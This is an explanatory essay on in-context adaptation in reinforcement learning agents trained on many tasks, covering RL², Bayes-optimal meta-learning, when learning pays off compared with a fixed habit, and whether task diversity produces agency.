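# In-context adaptation in agents trained on varied tasks, and whether it shows that diverse environments produce agency

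## How an agent can learn with fixed weights, and the claim about agency

In-context adaptation occurs when a trained artificial agent improves at an unfamiliar task while the weights of its neural network (the numbers that training adjusts) stay fixed and only the contents of its memory change. Researchers usually produce this ability by training one network with reinforcement learning on many different tasks. Such an agent can search a maze it has never seen until it finds the target, then take a shorter route on its second attempt. *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Moeini, Wang and colleagues, 2025) traces this line of work back to 2016.

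Training a network on thousands of tasks can leave it able to explore and adjust, whereas training it on one task tends to leave it with a habit. The experiments do not directly test whether varied environments turn a network into an agent in some fuller sense, though the results raise that possibility. Seeing how that possibility differs from what the experiments test requires some detail about how the training works.

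### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. At each step the agent observes its surroundings, takes an action, and receives a reward, a number that the designer has tied to success. The standard mathematical model, the Markov decision process, consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a rule that gives the probability of each next state, and a reward function. A policy maps what the agent observes to the probabilities of its actions. The return is the sum of rewards, usually with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor γ a little below 1. The goal of training is to find the policy with the highest expected return.

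In current systems the policy is a neural network. Running the network once to pick an action is a forward pass. Changing the weights in response to reward takes a separate and more demanding computation, the backward pass. In ordinary reinforcement learning all the learning happens in the backward pass, and it is slow. Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016) pointed out in *RL²* that the best systems of the time needed tens of thousands of games, or nearly 40 days of nonstop play, to master one Atari title, where a human player had needed two hours.

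In many tasks, the agent also can't observe the whole state. *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Beck, Vuorio and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a robot chef in a stranger's kitchen, which has to find the pots and spices and remember where they are. The best action in a partially observed task like this depends on what the agent has seen before, so the policy needs a memory. A recurrent network keeps its memory in a hidden state, a vector of activations that it passes from each step to the next. A transformer, the architecture behind language models, uses a stored stretch of past observations. Both kinds of memory can change at every step while the weights stay fixed.

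### Training a network to learn

In November 2016 two groups published nearly the same idea. Duan and colleagues, at Berkeley and OpenAI, called theirs RL², for "fast reinforcement learning via slow reinforcement learning". Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, at DeepMind, called theirs deep meta-reinforcement learning in *Learning to reinforcement learn*. Both groups used a recurrent network and made the identity of the task one of the hidden facts it had to work out.

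In this section, a trial is one attempt at a task, after which the world resets but the agent keeps its memory. An episode is a series of trials on the same task, after which the agent's memory is also reset. These definitions follow *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team, 2023), which describes agents trained in DeepMind's XLand environment. Duan and colleagues swap the two terms.

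The training loop goes as follows.

1. Draw a task at random from the task distribution and blank the agent's memory.
2. Let the agent act. At every step the network receives the current observation together with its own last action and the reward that followed.
3. When the trial ends, reset the world, keep the memory, and start the next trial on the same task.
4. After the last trial, add up the reward over the whole episode and adjust the weights, with any standard reinforcement learning algorithm, so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely.
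5. Draw a new task and start again.

At test time the experimenter freezes the weights and runs only the first three steps. Beck and colleagues write the quantity that training maximises as

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{M} \sim p(\mathcal{M})}\left[\, \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim p(\tau \mid \mathcal{M}, \theta)}\left[\, \sum_{t=0}^{HT} \gamma^{t} r_t \right]\right]$$

where θ stands for the weights, $\mathcal{M}$ for a task drawn from the distribution $p(\mathcal{M})$, τ for everything that happens in one episode on that task, $r_t$ for the reward at step t, H for the number of trials and T for the length of each. Ordinary reinforcement learning has the same formula with the sum stopping at T. Extending the sum to HT is what matters here, because an action in the first trial now gets credit for reward in the fifth. An agent that spends its first trial finding out where things are can score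 badly on that trial and still come out ahead. Nothing in the formula mentions exploration or learning. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey of the field, describes the pressure to explore as implicit in the objective. Some researchers leave the first few trials out of the sum altogether, which makes exploration free and, as Beck and colleagues note, encourages more risk-taking.

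There are two learning processes here at very different speeds. The slow one, or outer loop, changes the weights across many tasks. The fast one, or inner loop, runs inside a single episode and consists of nothing but forward passes:

$$\phi_t = f_\theta(s_t, a_{t-1}, r_{t-1}, \phi_{t-1}), \qquad a_t \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid s_t, \phi_t)$$

The memory $\phi_t$ is a function of the new observation $s_t$, the last action and reward, and the previous memory. The policy $\pi_\theta$ then uses the observation and the memory to pick an action. In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) describe a recurrent network with fixed weights as a state machine that can be a learning algorithm. Similarly, a program that keeps a running average learns from data without rewriting its own code.

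Some meta-reinforcement learning methods do change the weights in the inner loop. In MAML, the other standard method that Beck and colleagues describe, the outer loop finds a good starting point for the weights, and the inner loop updates them from there by ordinary learning. The term "in-context adaptation" covers only methods whose inner loop leaves the weights fixed.

Wang and colleagues ran a simple check that the inner loop really learns from reward. They removed the reward from the network's inputs and left everything else as it was. Performance on their bandit problems fell to chance. (A bandit problem is a row of slot-machine arms with unknown payouts; the player has a fixed number of pulls and wants the highest total.)

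### Two doors

A simple example shows what the outer loop selects for. Before each episode, a coin toss decides which of two doors has food behind it, and the food stays there for all five trials of the episode. On each trial, the agent opens one door and earns 1 if the food is there. The doors look the same in every episode.

A policy without memory that opens the left door with probability p has an expected reward of ½p + ½(1 − p) = ½ per trial, whatever p is, or 2.5 over five trials. A policy that tries one door, then keeps to it if it had food and switches if it did not, has an expected reward of ½ on the first trial and 1 on each of the other four, for a total of 4.5. No policy can do better, because the agent has no information about where the food is before the first trial.

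At the start of training, the network acts roughly at random and scores about 2.5. In some episodes it happens to return to a door where it found food. Those episodes score higher, so the weight update makes that response more likely. After enough episodes, the weights encode the keep-or-switch rule. The location of today's food is stored in the network's memory, not its weights, and takes only one bit.

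If the food is always on the left, a fixed habit of going left earns 5. The keep-or-switch rule can match that score if it tries left first, but can't beat it, so training doesn't favor the rule. Now suppose the food is on the left in a fraction q of episodes, with q at least ½. The habit earns 5q and the rule, trying left first, earns q + 4, so the advantage of learning is 4(1 − q). At q = 0.9 the rule earns 4.9 and the habit 4.5, so training still favors learning, but much less strongly than at q = ½.

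Wang and colleagues built a real counterpart by adapting a 1949 experiment by the psychologist Harry Harlow. Harlow showed monkeys two unfamiliar objects, one of which always covered food, and swapped their positions at random between trials. After much practice with many pairs, the monkeys guessed on the first trial with a new pair and chose correctly from then on. In the simulated version, the agent saw two photographs on a screen and turned its gaze to one, receiving a reward of 1 or −1. Each episode had up to ten trials. The researchers then froze the agent's weights and tested it on photographs it had not seen in training. A successfully trained agent chose the rewarded picture from the second trial on, whichever one it had picked first. Only 43 percent of training runs reached maximum performance with the better of two architectures, and 26 percent with the simpler one.

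Duan and colleagues' mazes are a harder case. They trained an agent on 1,000 randomly generated small mazes, with two trials in each, and tested it on 1,000 new mazes from the same generator. In the best training run, successful routes averaged 52.4 steps on the first trial and 39.1 on the second, and in 91.7 percent of mazes the second route was no longer than the first. When the agent got three more trials, the average rose again to about 43 steps. On mazes larger than any in training, the share with a second route no longer than the first fell to 71.4 percent. Even in small mazes, the agent sometimes lost track of the target and searched for it again.

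The same paper compares RL² on bandit problems with the Gittins index, a calculation that (up to some numerical approximation) gives Bayes-optimal play, the highest expected reward given the task distribution and the evidence so far. With 5 arms and 10 pulls, RL² collected 6.7 on average, against 6.6 for the Gittins index and 5.0 for random choice. With 50 arms and 500 pulls, it fell behind the Gittins index, 438.9 against 463.7. Duan and colleagues then trained the same architecture to imitate the Gittins player, and it caught up. So the network was capable of the better learning rule, but the outer loop had failed to find it. When an agent trained on varied tasks fails to adapt, the training may therefore have fallen short even though the tasks called for learning.

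### Learning, or recognising a familiar task

In the two-door room, learning where the food is and recognising which of two familiar tasks one is in are the same thing, but in unfamiliar tasks they can differ. *Towards Provable Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues that the network cannot merely have memorised its training tasks, because its performance keeps rising with experience even in test tasks that differ drastically from them. It concludes that the only plausible explanation is that the forward pass carries out some reinforcement learning process. Moeini and colleagues treat that as a hypothesis, and for the early systems they report an alternative, in which the network identifies the training task that the new one most resembles and acts as if it were in that task. Such a network would also improve with experience, but only as far as the new task resembles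 the training task.

The early evidence fits the rival explanation fairly well. Moeini and colleagues say that the first systems did well only on tasks similar to those in training. Wang and colleagues also found that what their agents learned reflected the training distribution. When the payouts of two arms always moved in opposite directions during training, the agents learned to exploit the link, but they did worse than agents without that training when the arms were independent. Later systems generalise more widely, and as of 2025 Moeini and colleagues considered the reason an open problem.

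How far a test task is from the training tasks therefore matters a great deal. Success on new tasks from the same generator is evidence of adaptation, but it does little to show whether the inner loop is a general method of learning or a good way of looking up known cases.

### First attempts and later ones

If a sign marks the door with the food and moves whenever the food does, a policy with no memory can earn 5, provided that it reads the sign. This is zero-shot generalisation: good performance on an unseen task at the first attempt. In *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021) define it to exclude any further training on the test task and any data from it beforehand. Without the sign, no policy can do better than one half on the first trial, so any gain has to come on later trials. The Adaptive Agents Team notes that any agent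 with limited abilities will face tasks in which it cannot succeed zero-shot but could make progress by learning quickly from feedback.

An experimenter can separate zero-shot generalisation from in-context adaptation by freezing the agent's weights and running several trials on an unseen task. The first-trial score measures generalisation, and any improvement in later trials measures adaptation. An agent can be good at one and poor at the other. A high score on the fifth trial is not evidence of adaptation if the first-trial score was just as high.

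An agent can adapt within a single trial and still be classed as zero-shot. Kirk and colleagues allow the policy to depend on everything it has seen so far, so an agent that looks around for ten seconds and then acts on what it saw counts as zero-shot. *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues, 2021) shows that when an agent has trained on only a limited number of conditions, a new condition is in effect partially observed, even if the agent can see the whole state. Training left some things undetermined, and the agent can only find those out by acting. Single-trial scores on unseen levels may therefore include some adaptation, and a flat curve across trials does not strictly prove that there was none.

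### What can vary

"Diverse tasks" can mean many tasks or tasks that differ a lot, and tasks can differ in several ways. Kirk and colleagues model each task as having a context, hidden or visible, that determines everything about the task except the available actions. The random seed of a game level is one example. The table lists the main things a context can change.

| What varies | Example |
| --- | --- |
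| Layout and starting position | levels of the Procgen games, which a program generates from random seeds |
| Appearance | colours and camera angles in the Distracting Control Suite |
| Physics | road surfaces for a self-driving car |
| Goals, and so the reward | the journey the car has to make |
| Objects and rules | in XLand 2.0, which objects turn into which when they touch |
| Other players | teammates and opponents in XLand 2.0 |

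These kinds of variation are not interchangeable. If the two-door room were painted a million different colours but the food stayed on the left, there would be a million tasks, and one habit would solve them all. Duan and colleagues write that an agent has to act on its belief about which task it is in as long as different tasks require different strategies. The example of the sign over the door adds a second condition, that the difference between tasks must not be plain from the first observation. The number of training tasks doesn't show whether either condition is met. In XLand 2.0, the designers could partly or wholly hide the rules from the agent, and hidden rules that vary between tasks make experimenting worthwhile.

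When tasks vary, an agent can also earn more reward overall by giving up some immediate reward for information. Wang and colleagues trained an agent on bandits with eleven arms. One of the first ten arms gave a reward of 5, the other nine gave 1, and the position of the good arm changed from episode to episode. The eleventh arm gave between 0.1 and 1, and the amount revealed which arm was the good one. On the first of five pulls, the eleventh arm gave 0.55 on average, while a random choice among the other ten gave 1.4. The trained agent pulled the eleventh arm once and then the good arm four times, for an expected total of 20.55. Choosing one of the ten at random and staying with it would have given an expected total of 7.

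### Two claims

The first claim is that diversity produces adaptation. According to this claim, if the training tasks become more numerous or more different in a way that changes what the agent should do, the trained agent improves across trials on held-out tasks when it otherwise would not. Experimenters can test this directly by changing only the task distribution and comparing performance on the later trials.

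The second claim, that diversity produces agency, does not follow from the first. The two-door agent adapts perfectly, but a few lines of hand-written code with one bit of memory would adapt just as well, and few people would call that code an agent in any sense that matters.

The second claim has a precedent in the philosophy of biology, the environmental complexity thesis. Godfrey-Smith (1996) proposed it in *Naturalism and teleology*, the opening chapter of *Complexity and the Function of Mind in Nature*: "The function of cognition is to enable the agent to deal with environmental complexity." As a reviewer in Times Higher Education observed, the thesis is about why the basic mental tool kit is there and does not depend on any theory of how it works. Seth defended a variant in which complex behaviour, or complex machinery behind it, serves to produce well-adapted responses to a variable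 environment, which comes close to the idea of a varied task distribution. Lyon, in *Environmental complexity, adaptability and bacterial cognition*, applied the thesis to bacteria, where microbiologists already use the number of signalling proteins in a genome as an indicator of how complex the organism's surroundings are. But Godfrey-Smith's thesis assumes an agent and explains what cognition is for. Someone can accept it while denying that a complex environment is enough to produce cognition, let alone to turn a non-agent into an agent.

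To test the second claim, researchers need things to look for. Theories of agency disagree about which ones are essential, but five marks cover most of what people have in mind, and each comes in degrees:

- pursuing a goal across changed circumstances
- seeking information
- modelling the world, in the sense of holding information that predicts what one's actions will bring about
- planning
- having goals that did not come from outside

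The eleven-armed bandit is a clean but tiny example of the second mark. None of the agents described so far gives evidence of the fifth, since the experimenters wrote every reward function.

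## When a varied set of tasks makes learning the best policy

In the two-door room, learning works better than a fixed habit because the food moves between episodes and the agent has time to use what it finds out. The same reasoning applies to any collection of tasks. It explains why training on many tasks tends to produce an agent that learns, and predicts that some collections will produce a fixed habit even when their tasks differ a great deal.

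### The task as a hidden variable

The general argument comes from *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang and colleagues, 2019), which uses θ for whatever distinguishes one task from another. The trainer draws θ from a distribution P(θ) at the start of each episode, and the agent never observes it.

The argument is easiest to follow for prediction, where the agent has no actions to choose. Suppose a trainer has two coins, one that lands heads 80 percent of the time and one that lands heads 20 percent of the time, and uses each in half of 1,000 episodes. Before every toss, the network gives a probability of heads. Its penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome. The first toss comes up heads in about 500 episodes, about 400 with the first coin and 100 with the second. In those 500 episodes, the second toss comes up heads about 400 × 0.8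 + 100 × 0.2 = 340 times, or 68 percent of the time. The network has received the same inputs in all 500, so it must give the same probability in each, and 0.68 gives the lowest average penalty.

Bayes' rule gives the same number. After one head, the probability of the first coin rises from 0.5 to 0.8, and 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. Nobody programmed the rule into the network. Among the training episodes that share a given history, the mix of tasks simply is the Bayesian posterior, the probability of each task given that history. Ortega and colleagues describe the training samples as implicitly filtered by Bayes' rule. In general, the best prediction of the next observation $x_t$ after the history $x_{<t}$ is

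$$\pi^*(x_t \mid x_{<t}) = \sum_\theta P(\theta \mid x_{<t})\, P(x_t \mid \theta, x_{<t})$$

which averages the predictions for the separate tasks, weighted by how probable each task now is.

To compute this, the network's memory has to hold everything in the history that helps predict the future, and it can drop the rest. If a coin's bias is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, only the numbers of heads and tails matter, and after h heads in n tosses the best prediction for the chance of heads on the next toss is (h + 1)/(n + 2). Heads-then-tails and tails-then-heads lead to the same prediction, so they can share one memory state. Ortega and colleagues trained a recurrent network with 20 units on sequences of ten such tosses and plotted its memory along its two main directions of variation. The plot closely resembled the grid of states that a program counting heads and tails would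 pass through.

Choosing actions is harder because an action affects what the agent will know later as well as what it earns now. Let b stand for the agent's belief, meaning its current probabilities over tasks, and let k be the number of steps left. The highest total reward that any policy can expect is then

$$V_k(b) = \max_a \Big\{\, \mathbb{E}[r \mid b, a] + \mathbb{E}\big[V_{k-1}(b') \mid b, a\big] \Big\}, \qquad V_0 = 0$$

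where b′ is the belief after the agent has seen the result of action a. (This version fits bandits, where only the belief changes. In a maze the agent's position would enter too.) A policy that takes the maximising action at every step is Bayes-optimal. An exploratory action has to pay for itself through the second term, by leading to beliefs that allow better choices later.

A two-armed bandit shows the trade between immediate payout and information. One arm pays 1 with a known probability of 0.55. The other pays 1 with an unknown probability that is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1, so its expected payout is 0.5. The known arm is better if only one pull is left, but with two left it is better to try the unknown arm first. If it pays, which happens half the time, its expected payout on the next pull rises to 2/3 and the player stays with it. Otherwise, the player switches to the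 known arm. The expected total is 0.5 + ½ × 0.667 + ½ × 0.55 ≈ 1.108, compared with 1.10 for pulling the known arm twice. On average, the player gives up 0.05 on the first pull and gains about 0.058 on the second.

How an agent explores depends on the training signal as well as the diversity of its tasks. Ortega and colleagues describe a second scheme, in which the agent is trained to predict what an expert who already knows the task would do, and acts by sampling from its predictions. This produces Thompson sampling, in which the agent takes each action with the probability, given the evidence so far, that the expert would take it. Such an agent explores because it is unsure which expert to follow, but it won't take an action solely for the information it reveals. In the eleven-armed bandit of Wang and colleagues, the eleventh arm is useful only for revealing which arm is good. An expert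 who already knows the good arm has no reason to pull the eleventh, so an agent trained to predict that expert would never pull it either.

The argument shows which policy is best, but training may not find it. Ortega and colleagues assume that the network can represent the best policy, that its memory is large enough, and that training reaches the optimum, which they call a very strong assumption. In the coin problem, many histories lead to the same prediction, so the network has relatively little to learn. When histories can't be grouped this way, the number of distinct responses grows exponentially with episode length.

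The separate tasks can also arise without a designer. Ortega and colleagues consider a predictor that receives one endless stream from a single source. Because the predictor has a finite number of memory states, it must return to at least one of them repeatedly. Each stretch between returns begins with the same memory, but the source may be in a different condition, so the stretches serve as different tasks. One long-running environment can therefore train a system to adapt, but the system's designers cannot easily control what it learns to adapt to.

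Ortega and colleagues suggest that principles of rationality may emerge from a system's interaction with its environment and need not exist beforehand. Their argument supports this for one principle, maximising expected reward under uncertainty, but the trainer still supplies the reward.

### Comparing trained networks with the exact calculation

Mikulik and colleagues tested the theory on problems small enough to solve exactly. They used ten prediction tasks and four two-armed bandits, each with 20 steps per episode. In the prediction tasks, the network forecast draws from distributions (coins, three-sided dice and two continuous kinds) whose parameters changed from episode to episode. They trained ten networks on each task and compared them over 500 episodes with the exact solution, which for the bandits was a player using the Gittins index.

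The trained networks' predictions and rewards were virtually indistinguishable from those of the Bayes-optimal solutions. The ten runs differed early in training, then converged on the same behaviour. The networks also stayed close to the Bayes-optimal solutions when test episodes ran to 30 steps instead of 20.

Two systems can give the same answers by different methods, so Mikulik and colleagues also compared the systems' internal workings. They used a definition from theoretical computer science, in which machine M simulates machine N if N's states can be translated into M's states so that, given the same inputs, M moves between the translated states as N moves between the originals and produces the same outputs. For networks the match can only be approximate. The researchers fed both systems the same inputs and trained a small separate network to translate one system's memory state into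 the other's. They then placed the translated state in the second system and checked whether its output agreed with the first system's.

In this check, the Bayes-optimal agent simulated the trained network closely, but the trained network did not always simulate the Bayes-optimal agent accurately. Mikulik and colleagues suspect that the networks keep more information than they need. An exact coin predictor is in the same state after heads-tails-heads as after tails-heads-heads, with a count of two heads and one tail. A trained network may be in two different states that give the same prediction. Both states can be translated into the predictor's single state, which can't be translated back into two. Training didn't penalise the extra information, so nothing pushed the networks to discard it.

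The match between states is also weaker evidence than it looks, because in the bandit tasks the states of untrained networks already translated well into the Bayes-optimal ones. According to the researchers, a large recurrent network with random weights sends almost every history to its own point in memory, so it stores the inputs in full and a translator can recover the counts from them. The agreement of outputs after translation is stronger evidence, because it requires the network to use what it has stored.

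These problems were very easy. A Bayes-optimal player of a two-armed bandit with win-or-lose payouts needs to remember only four numbers, the wins and losses on each arm, and the networks had 100 million training steps to learn something equivalent. Duan and colleagues' network did worse than the Gittins player on the bandit with 50 arms and 500 pulls. Mikulik and colleagues limit their conclusion to cases where the network can represent the optimal policy and training converges to it, and they say the suboptimal solutions in harder cases need further study.

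### When it pays not to learn

If training finds the Bayes-optimal policy, the next thing to ask is whether that policy involves any learning. Lange and Sprekeler (2020), in *Learning Not to Learn*, designed a bandit in which the answer can be yes or no. The player has T pulls, which they call its lifetime. One arm always pays 0. The other pays a random amount with mean μ and standard deviation σ_l. The mean μ stays the same throughout a lifetime, but each new lifetime brings a new value from a normal distribution with mean −1 and standard deviation σ_p:

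$$\mu \sim \mathcal{N}(-1, \sigma_p^2), \qquad r \sim \mathcal{N}(\mu, \sigma_l^2)$$

The tasks differ only in μ, so σ_p measures their diversity. The noise σ_l determines how many pulls it takes to estimate μ, and T determines how long the player can use the estimate. The random arm is worse on average, so a player who will never learn should always take the 0.

Lange and Sprekeler assume that the player tests the random arm n times and then commits to whichever arm looks better. The best number of tests is

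$$n^\star = \arg\max_n \Big[ -n + \mathbb{E}_{\mu, r}\big[ (T - n) \times \mu \times p(\hat{\mu} > 0) \big] \Big]$$

Each of the n tests loses 1 on average, which gives the −n term. The estimate $\hat{\mu}$ combines the n observed payouts with the prior mean of −1. If $\hat{\mu}$ is above zero, the player takes the random arm for the remaining T − n pulls and earns μ on each. Otherwise the player earns 0 on those pulls.

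Without noise (σ_l = 0) the problem takes a few lines. One pull reveals μ exactly, so the player never needs a second test. On each later pull the player earns μ if it is positive and 0 if it isn't, and the average of that over all possible values of μ is

$$G = \sigma_p\, \varphi(1/\sigma_p) - \Phi(-1/\sigma_p)$$

where φ is the density of the standard normal distribution and Φ its cumulative probability. Testing pays when (T − 1)G is greater than 1. For σ_p = 2, φ(0.5) = 0.352 and Φ(−0.5) = 0.309, so G = 0.704 − 0.309, or about 0.396 with less rounding. Three later pulls then bring in 1.19, which covers the cost of the test, and two bring in only 0.79. The shortest lifetime in which a test pays is therefore four pulls.

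| Spread of the tasks, σ_p | Chance that the random arm is better | Gain per later pull, G | Shortest lifetime in which a test pays |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 31% | 0.396 | 4 |
| 1 | 16% | 0.083 | 14 |
| 0.5 | 2.3% | 0.0042 | 237 |

At σ_p = 0.5 the tasks still differ, and the random arm is better in one lifetime out of 44. But if a lifetime is shorter than 237 pulls, the Bayes-optimal player never tries the random arm, because exploring it would lose more reward on average than it would gain.

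Noise has a similar effect. With noisy payouts, the formula for G still holds if σ_p gives way to the smaller number $s_n$, where

$$s_n^2 = \sigma_p^2 \cdot \frac{n\sigma_p^2}{n\sigma_p^2 + \sigma_l^2}$$

This is how far n tests can be expected to move the player's estimate. Take the most varied tasks in the table, σ_p = 2, and set the noise at σ_l = 10. One test now tells the player almost nothing, and G falls from 0.396 to 0.0007. Under the test-then-commit rule, no amount of testing pays in a lifetime of 108 pulls. At 109 pulls the best number of tests jumps to eight. The tasks are exactly as diverse as before, and the minimum lifetime for learning has gone from 4 to 109. (A player free to give up after a few bad payouts would do at least as well as one who commits to eight tests, so the true minimum may be somewhat lower. Lange and Sprekeler defend their assumption by noting that their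 trained networks did settle on one arm soon after an early exploratory phase.)

The jump from zero tests to eight is an example of the sharp boundary Lange and Sprekeler report between conditions that favour learning and conditions that favour a fixed choice. They then trained recurrent networks with the RL² method across a grid of values of σ_p and σ_l. To measure exploration, they tested the networks on bandits in which μ was always −1, so every pull of the random arm was exploratory. The networks fell into the two groups the theory predicted. Some tested the random arm and then settled on one choice, and others took the sure 0 on every pull. Longer lifetimes moved the boundary so that more conditions favoured learning, also as predicted.

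In networks trained where learning was the best policy, the memory settled towards one of two end states, depending on which arm was better in that lifetime. In the other networks, it settled towards a single end state whatever the payouts were.

Training became unreliable near the boundary. Lange and Sprekeler trained 1,000 networks that differed only in their starting weights, under conditions just on the side of the boundary where learning is optimal. Some networks never chose the random arm, and the rest explored it to varying degrees. Further from the boundary, all 1,000 networks behaved alike.

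The example with σ_l = 10 and 109 pulls shows how such a split can arise. A player who never tests earns 0. The expected total is −1.24 with two tests, −0.47 with five, and +0.04 with eight. The policies between no testing and the best policy are therefore worse than both. Training improves a network in small steps, so a network that hardly ever tests will drift towards not testing at all, even though a policy with enough tests would earn more. The average over many training runs may then not describe any individual network, and Lange and Sprekeler similarly warn about pooling results from many trained networks.

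They also built a less artificial version, a 6 × 6 grid with three invisible goals. The goal with the smallest reward was always in the same place. The medium goal was in one of five places and the largest in one of 11, and both moved between lifetimes. When the agent reached a goal, it collected the reward and went back to the starting corner, so it could search first and then repeat the best route.

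Agents with short training lifetimes walked back and forth to the small, certain goal. Those with longer lifetimes searched for the medium goal, and those with the longest searched for the large one. Once the searching agents had found their goal, they took a shorter path back to it, and when too few steps remained to reach it again, they went to the small goal nearby. All the agents trained on the same collection of grids and only their lifetimes differed, so the same diversity produced a simple habit in some and what looks like deliberate search in others. The agents show two of the marks of agency to some degree, since they seek information and change their route to fit the circumstances, but only when their training lifetime was long enough to make searching worthwhile.

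### Change between generations

Biologists had reached much the same condition for animals. *On the Evolution of Learning* summarises a model that Stephens published in 1991, in which learning has an evolutionary advantage when events change between generations but are regular within one. If nothing changes between generations, an inborn response does as well without the need to learn. If events are also unpredictable within a generation, an animal can't use past events to predict later ones. In the bandit's terms, learning is favoured when σ_p is large and σ_l is small. *The Effect of Learning on Experimental Evolution of Resource Preference in Drosophila* (Mery and Kawecki, 2004) gives the usual expectation that variable environments favour learning and constant ones favour fixed responses. Stephens's version is more useful here because it separates variability between generations, which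 favours learning, from variability within a generation, which works against it.

Fruit flies breed fast enough for experimenters to test such ideas by selection. *Components of change in the evolution of learning and unlearned preference* (Dunlap and Stephens, 2009) studied the separate parts of environmental change. Lange and Sprekeler cite this line of work as showing that both change and predictability shape the selection of adaptive behaviour. In related experiments, reviewed in *Origins of Knowledge*, Dunlap and Stephens paired a bad taste with a colour or an odour over dozens of generations. The reliability of these pairings in a population's past shaped what its flies could learn. *Experimental evolution of prepared learning* (Dunlap and Stephens, 2014) reports lines of flies that were prepared to learn from different experiences. The ancestral environment had influenced which associations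 the flies picked up, not just how well they learned in general, much as P(θ) determines which conclusions a trained network draws from a few observations. This parallel concerns what selection favours and doesn't show that flies and networks learn by the same means.

### Outside the training distribution

A policy can be Bayes-optimal for one distribution of tasks and do badly on another. For the noise-free bandit with σ_p = 0.5 and a lifetime of 100 pulls, the best policy is never to test. If an agent that has learned this policy is then given bandits with σ_p = 2, it will keep taking the sure 0, while an agent suited to the new tasks would test once and earn about 38 per lifetime on average. Because the first agent never tries the other arm, it can't learn within a lifetime that the tasks have changed.

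Agents can also do worse when they have more or less time than they had in training. In Lange and Sprekeler's tests on grid agents, reward per step fell as the gap between the training and test lifetimes grew. Lange and Sprekeler note that an engineer who wants a robot to adapt quickly, before it breaks something, has reason to train it with a short horizon, but that a short horizon pushes training towards fixed habits or towards exploration too limited to find the best policy. Ortega and colleagues raise the wider problem that designers have no rigorous way to describe the structure of a set of tasks, so designers can't work out in advance which set would give an agent a particular ability or make it generalise beyond the training distribution.

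Even within the training distribution, a Bayes-optimal agent ignores risk and ambiguity, which people often expect a sensible agent to take into account. It considers only the average return, so it is indifferent between a certain 0 and an even chance of +1 or −1. It also treats an unfamiliar situation as if it knew the odds. Grau-Moya, Delétang and colleagues call these properties risk-neutrality and ambiguity-neutrality in *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022), and changed the training procedure to remove them.

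For risk, they made the simulated world respond to the agent's own expectations. Let T(o | a) be the normal probability of outcome o after action a, and V(o) the agent's current estimate of that outcome's value. During training the world drew outcomes with probabilities proportional to

$$T(o \mid a)\, e^{\beta V(o)}$$

With β below zero, outcomes that the agent valued highly became rarer than they would otherwise have been. When β is close to zero, the agent learns to value an action at approximately its mean return plus β times the variance, so a negative β makes it averse to risk. Grau-Moya and colleagues tested this with urns of ten marbles, where a green marble gave a reward of 1, a red one −1 and a white one 0. Agents trained with β = −1 mostly chose an urn full of white marbles over a mixed one. Agents trained with higher values of β chose the mixed urn more often.

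To study ambiguity, the researchers separately trained 20 agents on urns with white, green and red marbles. The agents agreed on the value of familiar urns but disagreed about urns with a new colour, so their disagreement could serve as a signal of novelty. A further agent, which saw only the valuations of the other 20, then trained on urns that also contained blue marbles. If the blue marbles had carried a penalty, this agent later avoided urns with yellow marbles, a colour that neither it nor the other 20 had met in training, and if they had carried a reward, it sought those urns out. Similarly, in a grid world, agents with good experiences of a novel marble colour picked up more marbles of another new colour than agents with bad experiences. The experiments are small, but they bear on how much diversity can do by itself, because ordinary training on varied tasks left the agents with no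 particular attitude to the unknown. They acquired one when the designers added a way to detect novelty and decided whether it would be rewarded.

The theory also differs from most real training because it averages over every task the distribution could produce, while an actual training run may use a fixed list. If a network trains on 100 mazes, its effective prior is those 100 mazes, and the Bayes-optimal policy is to work out which maze it is in and then follow the known route. A short list of training tasks therefore rewards recognizing familiar tasks, the alternative that Moeini and colleagues report for the early systems, and does not reward anything more general.

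## Experiments that vary the number of training tasks

If training on a few tasks rewards a network for recognizing which task it faces, training on enough tasks should make recognition impractical and learning the better option. To find out how many tasks that takes, researchers have trained the same network on different numbers of tasks while keeping as much else fixed as they could. They began with supervised learning, in which a network sees examples with the right answers. The network has nothing to explore, so these experiments test only whether it can learn from the experience it is given.

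### From recognising tasks to learning them

Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues (2022), in *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers*, built their tasks from MNIST, a standard collection of pictures of handwritten digits. To make one task, they scrambled the pixels of every picture in the same random way and randomly reassigned the ten labels, so a scrambled 3 might be labeled 7. A transformer then read a sequence of labeled pictures from one task and had to label the next picture. They varied the number of tasks by changing the number of scramblings, and kept the underlying pictures the same.

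The trained networks behaved in three ways, depending on the number of training tasks. With few tasks, a network labelled pictures from its training tasks correctly at once and gained nothing from further examples. With more tasks, accuracy rose along the sequence of examples, but only for scramblings the network had trained on. Accuracy rose on new scramblings only when there were at least 8,192 training tasks, and it then rose even on pictures of clothing from another collection, Fashion-MNIST. In the middle case, the network was recognising tasks from its training, as Moeini and colleagues report for early systems, and only the tests on new scramblings distinguish this from learning.

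After 99 examples, the transformer labelled 74 percent of MNIST digits and 62 percent of clothing pictures correctly. An ordinary network that adjusted its weights after every example reached 70 and 51 percent. On two collections of colour photographs, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, the transformer scored 19 and 15 percent, compared with 10 percent for guessing, although the ordinary network did no better from so few examples.

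Training on many tasks was not enough by itself. Small transformers did not generalise to new scramblings, and across different architectures, memory size predicted success better than the number of weights did. A recurrent network with a much smaller memory than the transformer reached only 25 percent accuracy on MNIST. Memory size would matter if the network learns as it reads, because what it learns about the current task has to fit in its memory.

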